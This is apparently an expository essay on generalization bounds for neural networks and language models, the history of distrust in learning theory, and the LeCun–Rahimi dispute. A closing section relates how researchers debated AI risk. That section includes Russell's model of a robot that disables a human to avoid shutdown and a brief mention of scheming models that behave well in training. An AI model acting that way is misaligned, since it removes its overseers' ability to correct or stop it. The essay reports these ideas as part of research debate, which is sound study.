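Dziugaite and Roy had to retrain their networks to get these results. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues instead used standard methods for compressing networks to fit on small devices. They kept only 1.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, an early image network, and stored each with 4 bits. After they accounted for the weights' tolerance to noise, the effective size was 6.23 kilobytes and the bound on the MNIST test error was 46%.

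For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective 350 kilobytes. The compressed network misclassified 35% of the training images, and the bound on its test error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% error for guessing among 1,000 categories. The square-root formula would have given a bound of 123%, but they used a sharper inequality that stays below 100% for any network that gets some training images right. Because any such network gets a bound below 100%, the fair comparison is with guessing.

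In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) built compression into training. They fixed random starting weights and a random matrix, and trained only a short list of numbers, which the matrix turned into changes to all the weights. A computer can regenerate the random parts, so the compressed file stores only the short list, efficiently encoded, with each number rounded to one of a few values. Their smallest MNIST file took 0.38 kilobytes. The table gives upper bounds on test error, in percent, that hold with 95% probability.

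| Data set | Guessing | Best earlier method | Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed without data | Lotfi and colleagues, prior learned from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Lotfi and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the last column, although its numbers are much better. They trained a network on one part of the training data, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound on the rest. This is legitimate because the prior doesn't depend on the examples in the bound. But they found that nearly all of the learning happened in the first part, and that the divergence in the second was close to zero. The result was essentially Hoeffding's inequality for a single network on held-out examples, which doesn't explain why the first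 network generalized. Wilson cites the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight, but that figure comes from the last column. The bound that accounts for all of the learning is 58.2%.

### Language models

Language models bring two further difficulties. The theorem requires independent examples, but neighbouring words in a text are not independent. It also requires a loss with a limited range, but the usual loss for language models is unbounded. That loss is the average number of bits per token (a word or piece of a word), where a token to which the model assigned probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits, so a single token with a probability near zero can make the average very large.

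In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the examples, because tokens within a document are not independent. Since the usual loss has no upper limit, they also mixed the model's predictions with a share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.5, no token gets a probability below about one in 100,000, so the loss cannot exceed 16.6 bits. The mixing raises the loss by at most one bit per token. They trained compressed models from scratch on more than 9 billion tokens of web pages and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million parameters.

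Lotfi and colleagues got better bounds for their larger models than for their smaller ones, because the larger models compressed better. They conclude that this disproves the claim that larger models are merely better at regurgitating their training data. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that their models predict new documents better than guessing does, which a model that only recited its training data would not do. The bounds cover specially trained compressed models, and they do not limit how much text an ordinary language model can recite.

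*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extended the approach by counting tokens instead of documents, which greatly increases the number of examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) then derived a bound that depends on three quantities:

- the number of parameters per training token
- the variance of the loss from token to token
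- the performance lost when the weights are rounded to fewer bits

Developers who want the lowest loss for a given computing budget enlarge the model and the training text together, so the first quantity stays roughly constant. The other two shrink as models grow, so the guaranteed gap shrinks too, which agrees with what developers see when they train larger models. The puzzle of 2016 also takes a different form for language models. Wilson notes that many of them have fewer parameters than training tokens, unlike the image networks that memorized random labels.

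*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives bounds for a later stage of training, in which a language model answers questions and is rewarded when an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, accepts the answer. The answers are partly random, which the earlier bounds didn't allow for. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the sampling as adding random noise to the model's score for each token and picking the token with the highest total. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the noise and the model, so the noise can be treated as part of the data.

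They started from a trained model and counted only the change that further training made to it. They trained a "teacher" without restrictions, then taught a "student" to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, as few as one. The bound still holds because it depends on the student's file, not on the search that produced it. With 10,000 questions and 100 answers to each, storing the change in 100 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about 7 percentage points. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the starting model and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

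These are among the tightest results in the field, partly because they leave out most of what the model has learned. The starting model's billions of parameters add nothing to the bound. The theorem also requires the starting model to be chosen independently of the training questions, so it would not strictly apply if the earlier training text included them.

The choice of prior can make a large difference even when what is learned is a single sentence. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for the best instruction to give a language model that detects hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the wording of the instruction. For the question "Does this input contain hate speech?", ln(1/P(h)) was 39.6 when that model had no context and 26.9 when it was first given a sentence describing the task. The best bound was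 0.468, for the instruction "Is this hate speech?", which had a measured test error of 0.112.

### Does a bound on a copy apply to the original?

Most of these theorems apply to a compressed or randomized version of a network, while engineers use the original. Lotfi and colleagues listed this as a limitation in 2022 and left open how to relate the two. Wilson replies that the compressed versions often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that a deterministic network can have a bound too, since a distribution Q may put all its probability on one network. The second reply is correct, but the compressed file must then encode that exact network, and for an ordinary image network that file is far too large to give a non-vacuous bound.

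In February 2026 Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, closed the gap with a simple argument. Take a surrogate, a simpler model with a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two give different answers. So

original's test error ≤ surrogate's test error + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement takes fresh examples but no labels. This resembles the stand-in of Negrea and colleagues, except that here every term can be calculated.

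Bounds for unmodified image networks can be non-vacuous. In one experiment, the original network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%. A compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95% and a bound of 20.15%. Adding the disagreement between the surrogate and the original gave a bound of 35.06% for the original. Using a randomized surrogate gave 28.13%, while a bound based on the norms of the original's weights was about 4 × 10²¹ percent.

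The best result, 17.36%, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the remainder, which is an ordinary held-out test. The compressed surrogate also relied on held-out data, because Bazinet and colleagues first trained it on half of the training set and counted only the later changes in the bound. Those changes took about 0.03 kilobytes and improved the network little, if at all. So these bounds certify the original network but explain little about how it learned.

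### What compressibility explains

If a bound explains generalization, it should also be lower for the networks and data that generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two networks of 500,000 parameters each, one convolutional and one fully connected. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional network compressed better, had the lower error bound and was more accurate on the test set. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of the images, the convolutional network's bound rose above that of the fully connected network, whose bound did not rise. When they shuffled the labels, every error bound was 100%.

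Other comparisons gave similar results. Networks built to treat rotated images alike compressed better on rotated digits, and starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 35.1%. Zhou and colleagues had found a related effect when they trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. All the networks fitted their training data and could lose half their weights without much harm, but with further pruning, those trained on more random labels lost training accuracy faster. Zhou and colleagues also proved that a method that overfits badly must, on average, produce networks that need many bits to describe.

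The explanation is incomplete. Compressibility implies a small generalization gap, but a small gap does not imply compressibility. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, can predict well even though it has to store its whole training set. Lotfi and colleagues made no claim about the converse. They also reported that their 2022 bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger image networks tend to generalize better. The language-model bounds are better in this respect.

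A short file also does not explain why training on real data leads to compressible networks. The 2022 experiments imposed a short list of trainable numbers and found that it could still fit real labels reasonably well. The results did make one explanation less likely, because they showed that compressible solutions do not require the random variation between batches in ordinary training. The best CIFAR-10 bound for a ResNet was 75.3% when training used the whole data set at every step, which removes that variation, and 74.7% with stochastic gradient descent. The more basic reason may lie in the architecture, the volume of good solutions or the regularity of real images, and file length alone does not distinguish among these.

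### Compared with a held-out test set

A bound can beat guessing and still be far from the true value. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, February 2026) provides a clear example. The paper studies GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder, which is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal signals as combinations of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. Its measure of complexity depends on how many of the dictionary's features the model uses.

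They measured a loss of 7.37 bits per token on texts only 32 tokens long, with half of each prediction replaced by guessing. Their bound was 14.84 bits, and pure guessing gives 15.62. These losses correspond to giving the right token a typical probability of one in 165, one in 29,000 and one in 50,000. The bound is non-vacuous by the usual definition, but it guarantees very little of what the model can do. When they used less data to find the relevant features, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

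Much of this looseness comes from one approximation. The model used 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, and the bound needs the logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use a standard upper limit on this logarithm, about 24,600, but the limit is poor when nearly all the features are chosen. There are just as many ways to choose the 177 features left out, and applying the same limit to that choice gives about 1,050. The complexity term would then fall from 7 bits to 1.4, and the whole bound to about 9.3. But a model that uses more than 99% of the dictionary is weak evidence that a small set of features accounts for its success.

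Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal treat the model as fixed before they draw 70,000 fresh sequences, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly and gives a bound less than 0.1 bits above the measured loss. They acknowledge that this simpler bound is tighter than their own, but defend theirs as a structural explanation that breaks the total into meaningful parts.

The other bounds are also looser than those computed from held-out data. For Dziugaite and Roy's digit networks, held-out images gave upper bounds on error of about 3%, while PAC-Bayes gave 16–22%. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 unlabelled images to measure disagreement. If those images had been labelled, they would have directly given a bound of about 7.4% for the original network, instead of 17–35%. Unlabelled examples are often cheaper, so their method is useful when labels are scarce.

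A bound computed from the training data has two possible advantages over a test set. The first is that it needs no held-out examples, so all the data can go into training. At present this rarely makes up for the bound's looseness, but Zhou and colleagues calculated that the bound would be close to the real error if someone compressed an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy to 30 kilobytes. The second is explanation, since a compression bound identifies a property that is sufficient for good generalization. Zhou and colleagues say that such bounds serve as qualitative evidence that the property matters, not as measurements of the error. The compression results have some value by that standard, but a guarantee would have to meet a stronger one.

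All of these bounds still hold for every data distribution, provided the examples are independent and the prior is fixed in advance. But each function now has its own margin of error, which is large for a network that has memorized noise and can be small for one that has found a pattern. The bounds do not determine whether a short description will fit a given data set, which depends on the data and has to be found by experiment.

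## What standing does learning theory have among deep learning researchers?

Engineers had used large networks for years before anyone could prove a non-vacuous generalization bound for one. Some of the people who built those networks remember theory having more influence over the field. In their account, researchers neglected neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s because nobody could prove that training would bring the error on the training examples close to its lowest possible value. Such a proof is called a convergence guarantee, and it is different from a generalization bound.

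### The distrust of non-convex training

Training searches for the lowest point of a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the training loss. The landscape is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Every flat spot on a convex landscape is a lowest point, so gradient descent with small enough steps cannot get stuck anywhere higher. Linear models and support vector machines have convex losses, but neural networks do not.

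Yann LeCun's slides *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, from around the time of the 2007 NIPS machine learning conference, illustrate non-convexity with a network of one input, one hidden unit and one output. The network has to return 0.5 for the input 0.5, and −0.5 for −0.5. Suppose it computes w₂ · tanh(w₁x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.08 solve the task, and so do w₁ = −1 and w₂ = −1.08. Halfway between these solutions both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and its squared error is 0.25. If the loss were convex, the error at the midpoint could not be higher than at both ends. The slope at the midpoint is also zero in every direction, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

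Larger networks can also have local minima, points that are lower than their surroundings but not the lowest overall. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest gave another reason for concern in 1988, when they proved that deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given training set is NP-complete. This means no fast method can do it for every training set unless P equals NP. This worst-case result leaves open whether the training sets people use are hard.

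In the slides, LeCun accused the NIPS community of an epidemic of "convexivitis" and gave test results to show what it was missing. On 58,320 cluttered test images, a support vector machine had an error rate of 43.3% and a convolutional network 7.8%. On a slide titled "Theoretical Guarantees are overrated", he wrote that if the evidence supports something that no theorem guarantees, the theory is inadequate, and then that "when empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." These claims differ because a network that trains well without a guarantee contradicts no theorem, just as a network that generalizes well does not contradict a vacuous bound. On the same slide, LeCun also urged researchers to keep looking for guarantees.

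### Other reasons for the lean years

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, gives a different explanation for the neglect. Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes him as saying that in the 1990s other methods were easier for a novice and "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems." LeCun's own slides partly support this. On handwritten digits, a plain network with 800 hidden units had an error of 1.6%, slightly worse than the 1.4% of a support vector machine. Convolutional networks reached 0.6–0.8%, but their design is especially suited to images.

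The fear of bad minima also had a basis in practice. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006) reported in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that gradient descent from random starting weights often appeared to get stuck in poor solutions when networks had many layers. They studied training one layer at a time as a remedy.

KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), a summary of a podcast with Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, describes how hard it was to do research on neural networks. Bengio had to "twist my students' arms" to make them work on them, because they feared that conferences would reject their papers. LeCun described a paper that a computer vision conference rejected in 2011. The reviewers did not know convolutional networks, and they distrusted learned features because nobody could say what was going on inside, an objection that has little to do with convergence.

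The history *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes a different conflict, a long struggle between neural networks and symbolic AI, the school that built programs from explicit symbols and rules. Members of that school mocked and ostracized the network researchers. So the missing convergence guarantee was probably one of several causes, though LeCun gives it more weight than Hinton does. Industry never completely abandoned the method. By the late 1990s, a system from LeCun's group was reading 10–20% of all the checks in the United States.

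LeCun and Vladimir Vapnik also argued about generalization in the early 1990s, when they had nearby offices at Bell Labs. LeCun described their arguments to Gregory Piatetsky in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014). Vapnik held that support vector machines had a clear way to control capacity, the richness of the functions a model can fit, and worried that neural networks lacked one. "Vapnik really believes in his bounds," LeCun said. LeCun pointed out that neural networks have bounds as well, since their VC dimension is finite, but he thought bounds were secondary to the ability to compute complicated functions with little computation. He argued that a model needs this ability to recognize an object despite changes of position, scale and lighting, and that a kernel machine working on raw pixels lacks it. *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*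 (KDnuggets, 2015) describes a conference in Berlin that year where Vapnik was still challenging deep learning.

Researchers on both sides had reason to know that VC bounds were loose. In 1990, the experiments in *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* showed that on some simple functions the average error fell exponentially with the number of examples, while the worst-case bound falls only as one over that number. Doubling the examples halves the bound but squares an exponentially falling error, for instance from 0.01 to 0.0001. On other functions the error fell at the slower rate. In 1996 Peter Bartlett observed in *Generalization and the Size of the Weights in Neural Networks* that networks often do well with far fewer examples than weights.

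To avoid trouble with local minima, LeCun advised making the network much larger than the task requires, both in the slides and in answers to readers that FastML collected. A large network has many equally good minima, so it hardly matters which one training finds. But he added that large networks may overfit and therefore need heavy regularization. Although he thought guarantees were overrated, he accepted the classical view of overfitting until the random-label experiments showed that large networks can generalize without regularizers.

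### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received the NIPS "test of time" award for an older paper on random features, a fast substitute for kernel methods. Recht also co-wrote the random-label paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it had accumulated tricks that work well but are poorly understood.

LeCun replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He considered the criticism dangerous because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years. He said they did so because non-convex losses came with "no guarantees of convergence", and they retreated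 to methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking under a street light for car keys lost somewhere else.

LeCun blames the neglect of neural networks on the lack of a guarantee about optimization. His reply does not mention generalization bounds, though people sometimes quote this passage as a verdict on learning theory as a whole. His dispute with Vapnik shows that bounds also played some part in that period, but he did not claim in 2017 that they had caused the neglect.

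Rahimi replied in a short letter, *Response to Yann LeCun*, and disowned the position LeCun had attacked. "I don't think the problem is one of theory," he wrote. He thought the problem was teaching, because newcomers met entire models that worked as if by magic when they needed small building blocks, which he called simple experiments and simple theorems. He also mentioned that Moritz Hardt, another member of the random-label team, had told him a year earlier to fix the problem himself if he didn't like it.

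Rahimi and Recht said much the same in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They thought the most important part of rigor was better experiments, "not more mathematical theories". They complained that testing had come to mean beating benchmarks, whereas a physicist would run controlled experiments to explain a puzzle. One puzzle they raised was that an optimizer that lowers training error faster can raise test error. They attributed this to engineers adjusting a network's design until the usual optimizer works well on it, so that the design and the optimizer no longer have separate effects. They also withdrew part of the evidence in the speech, because a dramatic failure they had blamed on gradient descent came from a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and caused divisions by zero.

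The random-label study is a good example of what they were asking for, since it combines a controlled comparison with a theorem that has a short proof. In a blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist took up LeCun's image and defended searching where there is light. The theorist argued that someone who wants to use a method should not wait for a proof, but someone exploring unknown ground does well to start in the light and work outwards.

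A panel at the same conference discussed the purpose of generalization theory. According to the paraphrased notes in *NIPS 2017 Deep learning panel* (2017), the host, Sanjeev Arora, asked whether generalization was just a puzzle, since in practice one can hold out test data. Bartlett hoped that understanding why training finds solutions that generalize would lead to better algorithms, especially for very noisy data. Another panelist asked how knowing the answer would change what practitioners do, and said that choosing a family of functions with suitable built-in preferences is what matters on a new problem. A third said it was hard to beat the existing bag of tricks. The notes contain no example of a generalization bound that had changed what anyone built.

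### Did one paper kill the theory?

Nine years later, the retrospective essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong, claims that the random-label paper "arguably killed" classical deep learning theory. The author uses that term for the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to networks trained by gradient descent and derive bounds that explain their behavior. The author entered the field as a student in early 2016 and recalls cautious optimism that theorists would soon find the sense in which trained networks are simple.

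The essay's author calls its headline a bit of an exaggeration, notes that the field was not in good health before the paper appeared, and concedes that the paper did not address every theoretical approach. The author also argues that if the VC results are tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should be able to do anything useful on new data. This does not follow, because the VC lower bound holds for some distributions, and photographs need not be among them.

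A commenter objected that the author was lumping together several kinds of theory with different prospects. The commenter agreed that VC dimension is largely defunct but said that newer theories treat generalization differently. They compared these theories to physics before the Second World War, which had exact solutions for hydrogen and useful approximations for some extreme conditions but could not yet explain the sun. Physicists would have been wrong, the commenter argued, to drop that work for that reason.

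The author answered that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from, while theorists of deep learning still lack a comparable account of how training produces capable systems. The author sees a closer parallel in Lord Kelvin's 19th-century calculation that the sun and earth were about 20 million years old, when biologists needed hundreds of millions. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity or nuclear energy, so refining his calculation would not have helped. The parallel is imperfect because Kelvin's number was false, whereas an upper bound of 19 on an error rate is true. But it does fit theorists who tried to tighten bounds that ignore the labels.

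In the same exchange, the author wrote that people should invest much more in theory, but not in the classical approach. Wilson rejects the premise that deep learning ever required anyone to rethink generalization.

### Average-case predictions

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat the failure of classical theory as a reason to seek a different kind of result. They propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that follows the training process and predicts coarse quantities such as the loss. They favor "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". They want its predictions to be testable with simple experiments and accept that it will break down in small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases.

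One of their examples is the step size in gradient descent. Suppose the loss is ½λw², where w is a single weight and λ is the curvature. A step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so w changes sign at each step and shrinks. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so w changes sign and grows without limit. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, here 20, and engineers following classical theory would keep the curvature below it. In real networks that use all their training data at every step, the largest curvature rises during training until it is close to 2/η and then stays near that value. The loss oscillates, but training doesn't diverge. Theorists have since traced the stability to the shape of the loss, which makes the oscillations move the weights towards flatter regions. Nobody has a full explanation of why the curvature rises in the first place.

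The same program has produced a tool for setting hyperparameters, the numbers that engineers choose before training. With the standard setup, the best learning rate, or step size, falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small network is wrong for a large one. Theorists worked out how the learning rate and the starting weights should vary with width if a network is to keep learning features as the width goes to infinity. Under the resulting recipe, called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, the best learning rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune a cheap small model and use the settings on an expensive large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the proof concerns infinite width and doesn't fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths.

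Simon and colleagues write that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning." Simple power laws relate a model's loss to its size and to the amounts of data and computation used to train it, but researchers found these laws by measurement, and no theory can yet predict their exponents reliably. Simon and colleagues accept the modern statistical explanation of generalization, that training favors simple functions, but they want to know how training produces that preference and which measure of complexity, if any, it minimizes.

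*Quick Paper Review*, which has the same author as the LessWrong essay, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a useful one. It argues that people have so far mostly used learning mechanics to rederive facts that experiments had already established. Hyperparameter scaling is the exception, and even there one can get the recipe by experiment or from a toy model. A commenter argued instead that the theory of the learning process is now good, so its trouble in connecting with the largest language models suggests that the missing explanation lies in the data. The reviewer was not persuaded, because the theory of 2016 had also been sophisticated, and the random-label result had already shown that an explanation must refer to the data or to the particular function that a network learns.

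Some theorists of generalization bounds have also begun to work with averages. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ask in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* whether a method's test error can be estimated to within ε, with high probability, when the data source is drawn at random from a fixed family. Their 2023 impossibility results concerned bounds that must be tight for every source.

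### Generalization without random samples

In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) still prove bounds, but without assuming that data are drawn independently from one distribution, which nobody can verify, even in principle. They take two data sets, one past and one future, and bound how much a model's error can change between them. Their inequalities hold with certainty for any two data sets that meet the stated conditions. They use probability only at the end, as a possible reason to expect the two sets to be alike.

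For models that fit their data exactly with the smallest possible norm, the result has the form

average squared error on the new data ≤ D² · (N_all − N_old).

N_old is the squared norm of the smallest function that fits the old data, and N_all is the same quantity for the old and new data together. D² measures how much the old inputs leave undetermined at the new ones. It is the largest average squared output on the new inputs that a function of norm 1 can have if it is zero on every old input.

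Chatterjee and Zielinski's model with six weights illustrates this. After four training examples, the squares of its weights sum to 0.8, and it predicts 0.8 for a fifth example whose label is 1, so the squared error is 0.04. The smallest weights that fit all five examples have a sum of squares of 0.833. D² is 1.2, and multiplying it by the increase of 0.033 gives 0.04, the same as the squared error. In the "random" version of the data, where the examples share no feature, the sum of squares rises from 4 to 5 and D² is 1, so the formula gives 1, which is again the exact error. For models of this kind, the inequality is always an equality when there is a single new example.

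This approach distinguishes structured data from unstructured data without using probability. It still requires an assumption about the future, because N_all depends on the labels of the new examples, and anyone forecasting before seeing them has to assume that the norm will grow only a little. Raginsky and Recht argue that this assumption is about the data themselves and can be checked afterwards. They also say that their method does not extend straightforwardly to PAC-Bayes bounds or to bounds that use Rademacher complexity. Most of the non-vacuous bounds for deep networks are PAC-Bayes bounds, so those guarantees still depend on random sampling.

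In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) also disputes the textbook claim that bias and variance must trade off. He and others had earlier tested the standard advice to use a test set only once. Hoeffding's inequality for a single function does not cover a model chosen for its score on the test set, and researchers had been choosing models by their ImageNet scores for years. The team built a new ImageNet test set following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the models that had done best on the old set also did best on the new one.

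### Standing among mathematicians and among engineers

Bartlett, who proved some of the classical results on networks, now writes in the abstract of his lecture *Modern machine learning methods* that the performance of current methods "seems to arise through different mechanisms" from those of classical learning theory, statistics and optimization theory. His paper for the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians covers implicit bias, benign overfitting and unstable optimization. The November 2026 revision of *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* recommends it, along with Raginsky and Recht's paper, to readers puzzled that networks can memorize and still generalize. The notes also describe an early clue from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers, in which performance on new data kept improving after the fit to the training data had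 stopped changing.

Younger theorists describe the task in similar terms. In a talk at New York University, *Towards a Less Conservative Theory of Machine Learning*, Wu (2026) called the classical theories "conservative" because they require small steps for stable training and explicit regularization to control complexity, while deep learning does well without either. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) brought the point about training to a wider audience in a NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) tutorial, *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. They note that with the settings that work best in practice, training is constantly in an unstable regime that makes little sense in classical optimization theory. Bartlett (2025), in *Benefits of instability in gradient optimization methods*, presented proofs that early oscillations in training can help in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

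Work on the worst-case approach also continues. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* appeared in May 2026, and NeurIPS chose the 2025 paper by Gastpar and colleagues for a spotlight. Mathematicians met at the Oberwolfach research institute in Germany to discuss the foundations of machine learning. *Modern and Emerging Phenomena in Machine Learning* (Montúfar, Murray and colleagues, 2026) lists complexity, optimization and robustness among the topics. Simon and colleagues name several bodies that support theory, including the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a Simons collaboration on the physics of learning, and an institute for AI and fundamental physics funded by the US National Science Foundation. These are signs of standing among mathematicians and physicists, but they do not show what engineers think.

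*Quick Paper Review* makes the most sweeping claim, reporting pessimism about deep learning theory among the people who build AI systems, among academics (including some former theorists) and among independent AI safety researchers, apart from three or four groups. It gives no figures, and its author has a side in the argument. But Simon and colleagues, who are on the other side, also write that their confidence is "far from a universal view". Consistent with this pessimism, Phillip Isola taught students in a deep learning course at MIT in fall 2024 that the classical theories of generalization do not work very well for deep networks.

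The two sides disagree most about practical value. Simon and colleagues list several uses of theory, none of them a generalization bound, such as hyperparameter transfer, new optimizers and methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. The reviewer reports that deep learning engineers say academic theories of this kind have not been useful for large language models.

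## Did researchers carry the lesson over to warnings about AI?

Engineers lost trust in learning theory partly because large networks performed much better than its bounds could explain. A testable hypothesis is that researchers who saw this pessimistic theory fail came to discount other kinds of worst-case arguments, including the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

Several kinds of evidence would support the idea that researchers carried the lesson over to warnings about AI. Researchers might cite the failure of theory as a reason for dismissing the warnings. Practitioners, whose methods worked without guarantees, might be more dismissive than theorists, and people who learned the classical account and then saw it fail might be more dismissive than those who entered the field at other times. But self-reports miss influences that people don't notice in themselves,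 and differences between groups can have many causes.

At least two researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, have explicitly used the success of overparameterized networks to argue against expecting scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. This one case does not show how many researchers reason this way.

### Fetching the coffee

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed on Facebook. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain power and to stop others from switching it off.

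Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, offered a small mathematical model in which a robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human intervenes with a probability of 1%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1. Pressing is the best choice however small the probability, although nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a wish for power.

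Zador replied that attacking humans is risky because they may retaliate. With a 5% chance that others would destroy the robot in response, pressing the button would be worth 0.95, and the robot would do better to leave the human alone. Russell answered that this changes the problem he had defined. Both points are correct, because Russell had shown something about one model and Zador doubted that the world resembles it.

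Zador then compared the murderous robot to someone who looks for two numbers that add up to 4 and picks 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. The explanation of why large networks generalize is similar, since many bad solutions fit the training data but ordinary training rarely finds them. Zador did not draw that parallel, and instead argued that killing other creatures is not a particularly common solution in the natural world.

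LeCun gave engineering reasons for doubting the warnings. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared. If a machine still turned dangerous, he argued, a second one built only to neutralize it would defeat it, given similar computing resources. Russell replied that people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, since Facebook, where LeCun worked, had maximized clicks and later had to stop. LeCun took the same case as evidence that people correct such mistakes.

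Yoshua Bengio, who mediated, suggested that the two sides might accept different levels of risk. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, and Russell was not. If so, they disagreed partly about how much a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster should count, and experience with generalization bounds can't settle that question.

LeCun also objected that nobody yet had a good design for an autonomous machine that could pursue an objective in the real world. Until someone had the beginnings of one, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". That objection has weakened since 2019, because companies now run AI agents that complete long tasks on their own. LeCun did not mention overfitting, generalization bounds or the record of learning theory anywhere in the exchange.

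A reader of the transcript on LessWrong nevertheless suspected that LeCun was "seeing the same ghost" in Russell that he had seen in Rahimi during their 2017 dispute over convergence guarantees. The reader distinguished two questions, whether theory or experiment is the better guide to making AI more capable and which is the better guide to making it safe, and considered them close to independent. LeCun's success gives his intuitions weight on the first question, but the reader feared that he could be right about capability without this being good evidence about safety.

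The same reader guessed that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, would have drawn more attention in the era of symbolic AI, when researchers were more receptive to abstract theorizing. This is close to the hypothesis, but it is one person's conjecture about other people's motives.

### The reasons that researchers give

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The "AI Risk Discussions" website describes the project, which published 83 of the transcripts and a quantitative analysis by Maheen Shermohammed. Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The first, the alignment argument, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, the instrumental argument, is that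 such systems will have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

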